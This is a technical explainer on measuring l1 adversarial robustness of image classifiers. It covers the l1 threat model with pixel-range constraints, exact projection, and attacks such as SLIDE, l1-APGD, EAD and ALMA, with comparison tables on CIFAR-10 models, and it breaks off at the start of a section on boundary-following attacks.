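# Evaluating l1 adversarial robustness with ensembles of attacks and worst-case baselines

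## What l1 robust accuracy measures

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. For a classifier, it is usually an ordinary photograph with a change too small to alter what the photograph shows. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's ability to keep the right label under such changes. To measure it, an evaluator defines which changes count as small, then tries to find out for how many test images some permitted change makes the classifier give the wrong label. The l1 version limits the total change summed over all pixels, which the adversary may spread across many pixels or concentrate on a few.

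Random testing is a poor substitute for this kind of search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an adversary who looks for one may find it at once.

### Measuring the size of a change

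CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is a list of d = 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. A change δ to an image is a list of numbers to add to these values, one for each, and a norm measures the size of the change. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in δ, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute value.

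Take a toy image with four values and the change δ = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0). Its l1 norm is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0, its l2 norm is √0.46 ≈ 0.68, and its l∞ norm is 0.6. If the adversary spreads the same total evenly, as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the l1 norm stays at 1.0 while the l2 norm falls to 0.5 and the l∞ norm to 0.25. A limit on the l1 norm thus leaves room for concentrated changes that a limit on either of the other two would rule out. (A fourth measure, l0, simply counts the altered values. It matters later because one of the attacks in use for l1 began as an l0 attack.)

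A threat model states what the adversary may do. In the l1 threat model the adversary may replace an image x with any point of the set

$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : \textstyle\sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

where ε is the radius. The set is the intersection of two shapes, the l1 ball around x and the box [0,1]^d of valid images. The box is easy to forget, since all it requires is that the result still be an image. But a colour value of 0.7 can rise by at most 0.3, whatever the budget, and Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, observe that this matters most in the l1 case because the radii are so much larger there. On CIFAR-10 they use ε = 12. Without the box, the adversary could put all 12 units on a single colour value. With it, no value can move by more than 1, so spending the whole budget means touching at least 12 values.

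In practice, an l1 budget of 12 usually changes more than 12 values, because most values start somewhere inside the range from 0 to 1 and soon reach its end. Croce and Hein worked out which permitted change most increases a linear function, which approximates any smooth model over small changes. For images with uniformly random values and ε = 12, that change alters 24.67 values on average and pushes all but the last of them to 0 or 1. On trained models, their own attack ended up taking steps of roughly that sparsity, though the number varied by model. A typical strong l1 change therefore alters perhaps two dozen values heavily, under 1% of the 3,072 values in the image. The threat model also allows dense changes. A budget of 12 divided evenly over all 3,072 values moves each by about 1/256, roughly one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

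### Robust accuracy and its one-sided bound

Write f for the classifier and let the test set hold n images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. Robust accuracy at radius ε is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every } x' \in S(x_i) \,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the same quantity in terms of distance. Let δ*(x) be the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on x. The image is robust at ε exactly when the norm of δ*(x) exceeds ε, and robust accuracy is the share of images for which it does. An image that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change at all, so it counts as a failure at every radius, and at ε = 0 the formula gives back ordinary ("clean") accuracy. As ε grows the value can only fall. Robust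 accuracy is therefore a curve, and a published figure is one point on it.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because it depends on how the classifier handles every permitted image. The number of permitted images is finite, since stored pictures have finitely many possible values, but there are more than 10³³ ways just to choose which 12 of the 3,072 values to alter. Carlini and colleagues note that this usually makes the exact quantity intractable, whereas average-case performance can be estimated from only a few hundred or a few thousand samples.

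Evaluators fall back on attacks, which are search procedures that take the classifier and an image and look for a permitted change that produces a wrong label. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can verify this by checking that the classifier mislabels the altered image and that the sizes of the changes add up to at most ε. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the radius, or the search may have missed one.

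Let R_a(ε) be the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and on which attack a fails. Every image that drops out of this count is certainly not robust, while some of those that remain may not be either. Hence

$$R(\varepsilon) \le R_a(\varepsilon),$$

and the gap between the two is the share of images on which an adversarial example exists and the attack did not find it. Suppose a classifier gets 870 of 1,000 images right and an attack breaks 260 of these. The measured figure is 61%. The true one could be 61%, or 45%, or zero, but it can't be 62%. Further searching can only lower the figure, whether by running the same attack for longer or by adding other attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail (the pointwise worst case). Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" in this sense, as one would have to show that no attack works. Scionis and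 colleagues draw the practical consequence: a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and the number alone does not tell an evaluator which.

The inequality holds exactly for the tested images. Applying a figure to other images adds sampling error. For a value near 60% on 1,000 images, the sample size in both l1 studies, one standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

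### The basic attacks

Most attacks use a quantity that varies smoothly in place of the yes-or-no test of whether the label is wrong. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 4.6 at p = 0.01, so an attack that raises the loss lowers the probability of the correct label. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to determine which pixel values to raise and which to lower.

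Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this directly. It repeats the step

$$x^{(t+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(t)} + \eta \, s(\nabla L(x^{(t)}))\big)$$

in which s turns the gradient into a direction of movement, η is the step size, and the projection P_S replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. (The name says "descent", but here the steps climb the loss.) The search can get stuck, so evaluators often add restarts, further runs of the same attack from other starting points, and keep any success.

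PGD is a fixed-radius attack, which searches for a misclassified image within a radius ε that the evaluator chooses beforehand. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that causes misclassification. It returns a distance for each image, and the evaluator can use these distances to calculate the measured robust accuracy at every radius. Like PGD, it can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, because the distance it finds is never smaller than the true minimum.

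Attacks also differ in the information they use. A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs, typically by trying a change, checking the scores and keeping the change if it helped. Black-box attacks are useful in an evaluation even though a sound threat model assumes that the adversary knows everything about the defence, including its gradients. This is because a model can have gradients that are useless to an attack without being robust, a problem known as gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues note that masking may defeat the optimisation, but it does not shrink the space of adversarial changes.

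Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020. Its clean accuracy on their 1,000 images was 79.4%. At ε = 12, FAB, a gradient-based minimum-norm attack, reduced accuracy only to 78.9%, while the black-box Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, but the FAB bound is too loose to be of much use.

Adversarial training is a defence that uses an attack during training. At each step, the attack, usually a short run of PGD, generates adversarial examples from the current batch of images, and the model learns to label them correctly. According to Croce and Hein, most defences without some form of adversarial training have turned out not to be robust. But adversarial training complicates measurement, because a model may learn to resist the attack used in training and remain vulnerable to others.

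### The radii in use

A robust accuracy means little without its radius. Croce and Hein trained a classifier with 87.1% clean accuracy on their test images. Under l1-AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of four attacks, it kept 70.6% at ε = 8 and 60.3% at ε = 12. The customary values are these:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 12 | 60 (Croce and Hein); 40 (Scionis and colleagues) |
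| l2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| l∞ | 8/255 | 4/255 |

The l1, l2 and l∞ limits for CIFAR-10 allow quite different changes to an image. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the l∞ limit but has an l1 norm of about 96, eight times the l1 limit. Changing 12 values from 0 to 1 stays within the l1 limit but has an l2 norm of about 3.5, seven times the l2 limit. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains another, so robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness in another. For example, Scionis and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 model by Engstrom and colleagues, adversarially trained on l∞ changes, has a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 51.0% at the l∞ limit and 4.7% at the l1 limit.

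All of these radii are conventions. Croce and Hein took 12 from earlier work by Maini and colleagues, and also tested at 8 and 16. Tramèr and Boneh had used 2000/255, about 7.8, in 2019. The radius is even less settled for ImageNet, a much larger dataset of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein used 60 in the paper that introduced l1-AutoAttack, but in July 2026 Scionis and colleagues gave 40 as the standard AutoAttack reference. ImageNet results from the two studies are not comparable, because the same model will look more robust at the smaller radius.

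### Why l1 is measured less well than l2 and l∞

The field concentrated on l2 and l∞, for which PGD has had a standard form for years. For l∞, the best step moves every value by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, and for l2 it follows the gradient itself. The corresponding l1 rule moves one value at a time, which is far too slow for an evaluation limited to a few dozen or a few hundred steps. Croce and Hein found two different workarounds in use and no established version of PGD for l1. Black-box testing also lacked an established l1 method. Earlier l1 studies borrowed the Pointwise Attack, which was designed for l0, and the one black-box l1 method that Croce and Hein knew of had published results only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

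Weak attacks overestimate robust accuracy. For a model by Xu and Yang, Croce and Hein list an l1 robust accuracy of 59.63% from the original paper and 7.6% under l1-AutoAttack at ε = 12.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, exposes such overestimates for the other two norms. It evaluates models with AutoAttack and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks, so each entry shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Scionis and colleagues described it in July 2026 as covering l2 and l∞. The project's own page, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists l∞, l2 and "corruptions", which are non-adversarial damage such as fog or blur. That page is undated, and its newest entries are from 2024. An early version of the site explained that l∞ and l2 were the most studied settings and said other threat models would come later. Judging by both descriptions, l1 has not been added, and most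 published l1 figures rest on whatever attacks the researchers chose to run. Scionis and colleagues have since released their own benchmark that includes l1, with 30 models in it.

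## Gradient attacks within the l1 ball and the pixel range

Either part of a PGD step can make an l1 attack miss adversarial examples. The step direction that theory recommends changes too few pixels at a time for a short search, and in the first l1 versions of PGD, the projection back into the allowed set S did not return the nearest allowed image.

### One coordinate at a time

In geometric terms an image is a point with d coordinates, one for each colour value. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current image. A small change v raises the loss by roughly Σ gᵢvᵢ, and the steepest step is the v that makes this sum largest among all changes of a given size η. For l∞ and l2 this gives the standard steps, η·sign(g) and η·g/‖g‖₂. Under l1 the coordinates share one total, and

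$$\sum_i g_i v_i \le \max_i |g_i| \cdot \sum_i |v_i|,$$

so no way of dividing the total does better than spending all of it on the coordinate with the largest gradient.

An attack that follows this rule needs about two dozen steps to make a typical strong change at ε = 12, even if every choice is right the first time. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, also point out that a pixel at the end of its range may still have the largest gradient, pointing outward. The attack can then get stuck, picking the same pixel repeatedly without making progress.

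Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, wanted an l1 attack fast enough to use during training, so they let each step change many coordinates at once. Their attack, Sparse l1 Descent or SLIDE, starts with a change of zero and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Keep the coordinates whose gradients are largest in absolute value, down to a fixed percentile. Replace each of these gradients with its sign, and set all the others to zero.
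3. Scale the result so that its l1 norm equals the step size, and add it to the change.
4. Project the change onto the l1 ball of radius ε.

SLIDE also skips any coordinate that is already at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points out of the range. With the percentile at 99, a step on CIFAR-10 changes the top 1% of the 3,072 coordinates, or about 31. Croce and Hein ran it at ε = 12 with a step size of 3.06, which moves each chosen coordinate by about 0.1.

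Tramèr and Boneh tested this idea by attacking undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models for up to 1,000 steps and tracking the loss. With a suitable percentile, SLIDE reached a much higher loss than one-coordinate PGD. It also beat an l1 attack that Kang and colleagues had based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, whose steps shrink in proportion to 1/t at step t. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that this schedule gives the first few steps too much weight and makes the search more likely to settle in a poor local optimum. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, at their radius of 2000/255, the robust accuracies measured with SLIDE were within two percentage points of those measured with EAD, an l1 attack that needs more computation.

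Maini and colleagues instead draw a random whole number k between 5 and 20 at each step and move the k coordinates with the largest gradients by 1/k each at ε = 12. Their attack considers only coordinates that would stay within the pixel range. They used 50 steps in training and 100 in testing, and they report that varying k randomly reduced the gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh had encountered.

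Both designs replace the theoretically steepest step with one that changes more coordinates, because this is faster. Neither includes a rule for how many coordinates to change on a given model.

### What clipping hides

After a step, the total change may exceed ε and some pixel values may lie outside [0,1]. Both early attacks first project onto the l1 ball and then clip each coordinate to [0,1]. The result is always a permitted image, since clipping moves a coordinate back towards its original value and can only reduce the total change. However, it is generally not the nearest permitted image.

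Let u be the image after the gradient step. To project u onto the l1 ball alone, one takes the absolute change |uᵢ − xᵢ| in each coordinate, subtracts the same amount λ from all of them, and sets any negative result to zero. The right λ is the one that leaves a total of exactly ε. Croce and Hein derived the corresponding rule for the ball and the pixel range together (their Proposition 2.1). Let γᵢ be the room that coordinate i has in the direction of the step, which is 1 − xᵢ for an increase and xᵢ for a decrease. The nearest permitted image changes coordinate i, in that direction, by

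$$w_i = \max\{0,\ \min\{|u_i - x_i| - \lambda,\ \gamma_i\}\}.$$

If the wᵢ sum to at most ε when λ = 0, the projection uses λ = 0. Otherwise it uses the λ for which they sum to ε. Because this sum takes the limits γᵢ into account, any budget that one coordinate cannot use remains available to the others.

An image with three coordinates is enough to show the difference. Suppose x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.3), ε = 1, and a gradient step has led to u = (1.9, 1.1, 0.6).

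| | First | Second | Third | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image x | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| After the gradient step, u | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Projection onto the ball only | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Projection onto the ball, then clipping | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Exact projection | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

The step would change the three coordinates by 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. Projection onto the ball subtracts λ = 0.45 from each, which leaves 0.55, 0.45 and 0. But the first coordinate starts at 0.9 and can increase by only 0.1, so clipping cuts its change from 0.55 to 0.1 and leaves 0.45 of the budget unused. The exact projection accounts for this limit and needs only λ = 0.15. It changes the coordinates by 0.1, 0.75 and 0.15, which uses the full budget of 1. The result is also closer to u, at a squared distance of 0.855 instead of 1.1025.

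Clipping u first and then projecting onto the ball is still only an approximation. It gives about (0.93, 0.93, 0.53), which uses the whole budget but is not the nearest permitted image, since its squared distance from u is about 0.967.

Lemma 2.1 of Croce and Hein generalises the example. Write P(u) for the exact projection and A(u) for the approximate one. For every u,

$$\|P(u) - x\|_1 \ge \|A(u) - x\|_1,$$

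so the approximation never spends more of the budget than the exact projection does. It spends strictly less when the step has left the ball, the projection onto the ball still lies outside the pixel range, and one further condition holds. Either the exact projection uses all of ε, or some coordinate of u differs from x and lies inside [0,1]. These are weak conditions, and the example meets them.

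Croce and Hein conclude that clipping in effect makes part of S hard for the attack to reach. An attack that landed on an image in that part could keep it, because both projections leave images in S unchanged. But an attack whose steps keep overshooting the ball keeps ending up well inside S, while many of the most damaging changes use the full budget.

How often this happens depends on how many coordinates a step changes. Croce and Hein simulated single steps of length ε from random points of S, with random directions and different numbers of coordinates, and applied both projections to the results. The exact projection kept the points on the surface of the ball, but the approximate one left them far inside it when the step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates. SLIDE changes only 31. This makes sense because a step of length 12 moves each coordinate by almost 0.4 when it is spread over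 31 coordinates, so many of them overshoot the pixel range, while few do when it is spread over 600 and moves each by 0.02.

The running time of the exact projection grows as d log d, the same as for the l1 ball alone. As λ grows, the sum of the wᵢ falls piecewise linearly, with at most 2d points where the slope changes. The algorithm sorts these points and goes through them in order until the sum reaches ε. Wang and colleagues had found the form of the solution in 2019, as Croce and Hein acknowledge, but did not give an algorithm or analyze the running time. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do l1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, instead find λ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

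The shortcut of projecting onto the ball and the pixel range one after the other did less harm in the other norms. Under l∞, each coordinate has its own limit, so the ball and the pixel range combine into a single interval per coordinate. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that the shortcut is then exact in either order. It also shows that the shortcut is not exact in general for l2, although the result is always a permitted image. But at the small l2 radii in use, changes seldom go far outside the pixel range.

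Croce and Hein then compared the two projections by running SLIDE, their own l1-APGD, and the attack by Maini and colleagues with each projection on two CIFAR-10 models. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost every case. It improved l1-APGD a great deal but the two older attacks only slightly, so a better projection alone would not have made SLIDE a strong attack.

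An experiment by Shirian and colleagues shows how much clipping can weaken an attack when it is applied only after the search ends. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without adversarial training, using an l1 radius of 4 and limiting the change in any one coordinate to 16/255. l1-APGD broke about 92% of the 4,750 correctly classified images when it projected onto this smaller set at every step, but only 46.7% when it ran without the per-coordinate limit and they clipped the finished change afterwards. Clipping weakens the attack because it removes part of the change without reallocating it to other coordinates. SLIDE and the attack by Maini and colleagues have the same problem, but they clip after every step and can recover some of the loss, so the experiment overstates how much clipping weakens them.

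### The steepest step inside the pixel range

The pixel range also changes which direction is steepest. Moving a single coordinate was steepest on the assumption that this coordinate could take the whole step, and in an image it can't. Croce and Hein worked out the steepest permitted change, which is the δ that maximises Σ gᵢδᵢ subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0,1]^d.

The solution (Proposition 2.2) uses the budget on the coordinates with the largest absolute gradients first. In that order, it moves each coordinate in the direction that raises the loss until the coordinate reaches the end of its range or the budget runs out. The remaining coordinates stay unchanged.

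If the gradient at the earlier image x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) is g = (5, 3, −2) and ε = 1, the first coordinate can rise by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. That leaves 0.1 of the budget for the third, which should fall, so δ = (0.1, 0.8, −0.1) and the linear estimate of the gain is 0.5 + 2.4 + 0.2 = 3.1. The plain l1 rule would put the whole budget on the first coordinate, and clipping would then cut that change to 0.1, for a gain of 0.5.

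The number of coordinates changed in the steepest step depends on how far the leading ones can move before they reach 0 or 1. If pixel values are uniformly random between 0 and 1, this distance is too, whichever way the gradient points. Each coordinate then uses half a unit of the budget on average, so a budget of ε changes roughly 2ε coordinates. The exact average at ε = 12 is slightly higher, 24.67, because the last coordinate can usually move further than the remaining budget allows. Croce and Hein also prove a simple lower bound on the expected number, (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, which is 18.5 at this radius.

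The figure of 24.67 is best read as a guide to the order of magnitude, because it assumes uniformly random pixels and photographs do not have them. In an image that is mostly pure black and pure white, for example, a coordinate has either a full unit of room or none, and the steepest step at ε = 12 would change only 12 coordinates.

To speed up their older attacks, Tramèr and Boneh changed about 31 coordinates per step, and Maini and colleagues changed between 5 and 20. Although chosen for speed, these numbers are close to what the theory recommends once it accounts for the pixel range. But the ideal number varies with the image and the gradient, so any fixed choice will be wrong for many images. The steepest step is also the best move only for a linear function. Croce and Hein argue that an attack with 100 iterations would still make slow progress if it changed about 24 coordinates at a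 time from the start.

### How l1-APGD works

The name APGD, for Auto-PGD, comes from an attack for l2 and l∞ that the same two researchers had published in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The user chooses the number of iterations, and the attack sets its step sizes accordingly. In l∞ tests, it reached a higher loss at every number of iterations tried, from 25 to 1,000, than PGD with momentum (in which each step carries over part of the previous one) did at any of seven fixed step sizes. The l1 version also adjusts the number of coordinates that each step changes. According to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), ordinary APGD relies on clipping to keep pixels in range, while l1-APGD respects the range during the search.

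The basic form, single-ε l1-APGD, keeps every image it produces inside S. A 100-iteration run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 12 goes as follows.

The share k of coordinates that a step changes starts at 0.2, so the attack first selects the 614 coordinates with the largest gradients. It moves each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, with a total l1 step length of η = ε = 12. Each coordinate thus moves by about 0.02, or five brightness levels out of 255. The attack then applies the exact projection. Throughout the run, it stores the image with the highest loss so far as x_best.

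**The number of coordinates.** After every 4% of the iterations, here every fourth step, the attack reaches a checkpoint and resets k to

$$k_{\text{new}} = \frac{\|x_{\text{best}} - x\|_0}{1.5\, d},$$

where ‖·‖₀ counts the coordinates that differ from the original image. Each of the next steps therefore changes two-thirds as many coordinates as the best image found so far does. If x_best differs from x in 450 places, the next steps change 300.

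**The step size.** The attack then compares the new k with the one from the previous checkpoint:

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \max\{\eta_{\text{old}}/1.5,\ \varepsilon/10\} & \text{if } k_{\text{new}} \ge 0.95\, k_{\text{old}}, \\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If k has fallen by more than 5%, the search is still narrowing down to fewer coordinates. The step length goes back to its maximum and the search continues from x_best. If k has stalled or grown, Croce and Hein take this as a sign that the number of coordinates is about right and the steps are too long, so the attack shortens them. From 12, the length falls to 8, then 5.3, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.6, and reaches its floor of 1.2 at the sixth such checkpoint in a row. (The return to x_best happens within one run, so it is not a restart in the usual sense.)

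In the example with 450 altered coordinates, k drops from 0.2 to about 0.1. The steps still have length 12 and now move 300 coordinates by 0.04 each. If, much later, x_best differs from x in only 36 coordinates, a full-length step would move 24 coordinates by 0.5 each, enough to push many of them to the end of their range. The early steps make small changes to many coordinates, which reveals where the model is sensitive, and the later steps make large changes to a few.

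The projection shrinks every change by λ and sets the smallest ones to zero, so the number of changed coordinates can fall to roughly 2ε by the end of a run. These rules don't set that final number in advance.

### Starting from a larger ball

An attack that keeps every image inside S can take many iterations to find the highest losses, which Croce and Hein expect on the edges and corners of S. These points lie in the interior of any l1 ball with a larger radius, so the multi-ε version of the attack starts with a radius larger than allowed and shrinks it.

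The attack divides its iterations into three phases. The first 30% run with radius 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε, always within the pixel range. Before each new phase, the attack projects the previous phase's result onto the smaller set and continues from there. At ε = 12 and 100 iterations, it runs 30 iterations at radius 36, 30 at 24 and 40 at 12. Only the last 40 are restricted to permitted images, so a misclassification found earlier counts only if the attack can preserve it at the final radius.

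Spending 60% of its iterations outside the threat model made multi-ε l1-APGD stronger in Croce and Hein's tests on two CIFAR-10 models, one trained against l1 changes and one against l2 changes. Projecting from the larger ball gave the attack a starting point with a high loss, and within a few steps it overtook single-ε l1-APGD and two older attacks, SLIDE and the one by Maini and colleagues. The single-ε version also beat the older attacks, which levelled off early, and did better in 25 iterations than either of them did in 100. Croce and Hein always use the multi-ε version in their larger comparisons.

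The extra computation in l1-APGD adds little to the running time. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small network, 100 iterations took about 25 seconds with SLIDE and 27 with l1-APGD.

### Does adapting the number of coordinates matter?

Croce and Hein tested whether one fixed number of coordinates suits every model. They ran SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 models with five different shares of coordinates, equal to about 3, 9, 31, 92 and 307 coordinates per step, using one run of 100 iterations each. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at ε = 12, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Bold marks SLIDE's best setting for each model. All models except the first are named after the researchers who published them or their training method.

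| Model | Norms in training | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | l1 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 66.6 | **64.4** | 65.7 | 61.3 |
| Madaan | l1, l2, l∞ | 61.9 | 58.2 | **56.1** | 57.0 | 66.2 | 54.7 |
| Maini, "AVG" | l1, l2, l∞ | 71.7 | 64.4 | 53.8 | **51.8** | 64.7 | 50.4 |
| Maini, "MSD" | l1, l2, l∞ | 63.6 | 58.5 | 53.2 | **51.7** | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| Augustin | l2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | **48.8** | 59.3 | 74.1 | 37.1 |
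| Engstrom | l2 | 49.6 | 40.0 | **35.1** | 47.4 | 67.4 | 30.2 |
| Rice | l2 | 47.0 | 37.6 | **32.3** | 45.2 | 65.2 | 27.1 |
| Xiao | l∞ | **28.2** | 30.1 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 45.4 | 41.4 |
| Kim | l∞ | 38.4 | 30.6 | **25.1** | 34.9 | 58.3 | 18.9 |
| Carmon | l∞ | 41.4 | 29.9 | **19.7** | 24.2 | 64.4 | 13.1 |
| Xu and Yang | l∞ | 35.3 | 24.9 | **18.2** | 21.1 | 58.2 | 10.9 |
| Engstrom | l∞ | 34.0 | 23.6 | **14.2** | 17.0 | 59.4 | 8.0 |

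By default, SLIDE changes 1% of the coordinates. This setting is best for eight models, while 3% is best for three and 0.1% for one. The three models for which 3% works best were all trained with l1 attacks. A poor setting can make a weak model look strong. The Carmon model keeps 19.7% accuracy when SLIDE changes 1% of the coordinates but 64.4% when it changes 10%.

l1-APGD gives a lower robust accuracy than the best of the five settings on 11 of the 12 models. The margin is 1.4 to 3.1 points on the four models that had l1 attacks in their training and 4.9 to 11.7 points on the other seven. It fails on the Xiao model, the one with masked gradients. There l1-APGD leaves 41.4%, and even SLIDE at its default setting does better, though no setting matches the black-box Square Attack.

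These results show that l1-APGD is the stronger attack on most of the models, but not which of its features make it stronger. The experiment varied only the share of coordinates that SLIDE updates, while l1-APGD also differs from SLIDE in its exact projection, changing step size and larger starting radii. The separate evidence for the projection and the radii comes from the plots for two models.

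In an independent comparison from October 2026, Shirian and colleagues ran each attack once for 100 steps on six classifiers without adversarial training. They measured attack success, the share of correctly classified images that an attack breaks. l1-APGD's success rate was 2.7 to 7.6 points higher than SLIDE's on five of the classifiers. On the sixth, an ImageNet transformer called ViT-B/16 attacked at radius 20, SLIDE broke 71.1% of 800 images and l1-APGD broke 63.5%. SLIDE used its usual top 1% of coordinates, although Croce and Hein had chosen 0.1% for ImageNet after tuning.

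Results on the same transformer prove that l1-APGD can miss many adversarial examples. When Shirian and colleagues limited the change in any coordinate to 32/255 and kept the l1 radius at 20, the attack's success rate rose from 63.5% to 78.75%. Every change allowed under the extra limit is also allowed without it, so the run without it must have missed adversarial examples on at least 15% of the images.

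Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to a search with limited computation, and repeated runs partly support this explanation. On 700 images and another ImageNet network, ResNet-50, unrestricted l1-APGD had a success rate of 88.7% with one run and 92.4% with five runs together. With a limit of 64/255 per coordinate, the rates were 92.7% and 94.4%. The extra runs reduced the restricted attack's advantage from four points to two.

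Adversarially trained models, the usual subjects of a robustness evaluation, did not show the same pattern. Every limit that Shirian and colleagues tried reduced l1-APGD's success by more than 5% of its original value on two transformers trained against l∞ changes, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. On these models, the attack did need large changes in single coordinates.

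## Other l1 attacks, and where each one fails

SLIDE and l1-APGD are fixed-radius attacks, but most other gradient-based l1 attacks are minimum-norm attacks. Many of them work with the margin

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x'),$$

where y is the correct label and f_k is the classifier's score for class k, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The margin is positive while the label is right and negative once it is wrong. An attack has to make the margin negative and keep ‖x′ − x‖₁ small. These goals conflict, because moving back towards the original image tends to restore the correct label.

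### Weighing distance against misclassification

The elastic-net attack, EAD, combines the two goals in one sum. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, minimise

$$c \cdot \max\{m(x'), 0\} + \beta\, \|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2$$

over all valid images x′. The first term costs something only while the label is right, and the other two charge for distance. (Elastic-net regression uses the same mix of l1 and l2 penalties, hence the name.)

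The l1 term has a kink wherever a value equals its original, and ordinary gradient descent handles kinks badly. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then applies a shrinkage step, which resets any value within β of its original and moves every other value β closer to its original. With β = 0.01, a value that started at 0.5 and now stands at 0.508 returns to 0.5, while one at 0.53 moves to 0.52. Removing the small changes makes the perturbation sparse.

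To check that the shrinkage step matters, Chen and colleagues compared it with the change of variables that Carlini and Wagner's earlier l2 attack uses to keep pixels in range. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average l1 norm of EAD's changes from 22.63 to 13.56 with the shrinkage step, but only from 22.46 to 22.27 with the change of variables.

EAD is slow because it has to find a good value of the weight c for each image. The attack stops at an image that the classifier still labels correctly if c is too small, and makes a bigger change than it needs to if c is too large. EAD runs nine rounds of binary search over c, with 1,000 iterations each by default, and returns the smallest successful change it finds. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) report in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that the best c varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models, so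 an evaluator can't replace the search with one fixed value.

ALMA, the attack that Rony and colleagues propose, minimises the distance plus a weighted penalty on the margin, and adjusts the weight during a single run. The weight rises while the model classifies the image correctly and falls once it misclassifies it. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, an old technique for constrained optimisation. The textbook version nearly solves the problem for one weight before moving to the next. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for an attack with a few hundred iterations, so ALMA updates the image and the weight together at every iteration.

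Such frequent updates make the weight jump about, so ALMA smooths it with a running average. In an l2 test on one MNIST image, smoothing reduced the norm of the final change from 2.13 to 1.71. Two further rules deal with images on which the search stalls and with the refinement after a first success:

- If ALMA has found no adversarial example and the penalised quantity has fallen by less than 5% over ten iterations, the attack makes the penalty steeper.
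- The step size stays constant until the first misclassification and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value.

ALMA also divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect the attack. This is the right behavior because such scaling doesn't change the labels.

PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) also learns the weight, by alternating between updating the image and updating the weight. It handles the norm with a proximal step, which for l1 is a shrinkage step, as in EAD. Like EAD and ALMA, it needs gradients that point towards a misclassification. Croce and Hein did not include it in their 2021 comparison of l1 attacks.

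### Following the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of images where the margin is zero and the classifier's label changes. The closest adversarial example lies on or just beyond this boundary, so an attack can search along it without needing a weight to balance the two goals.

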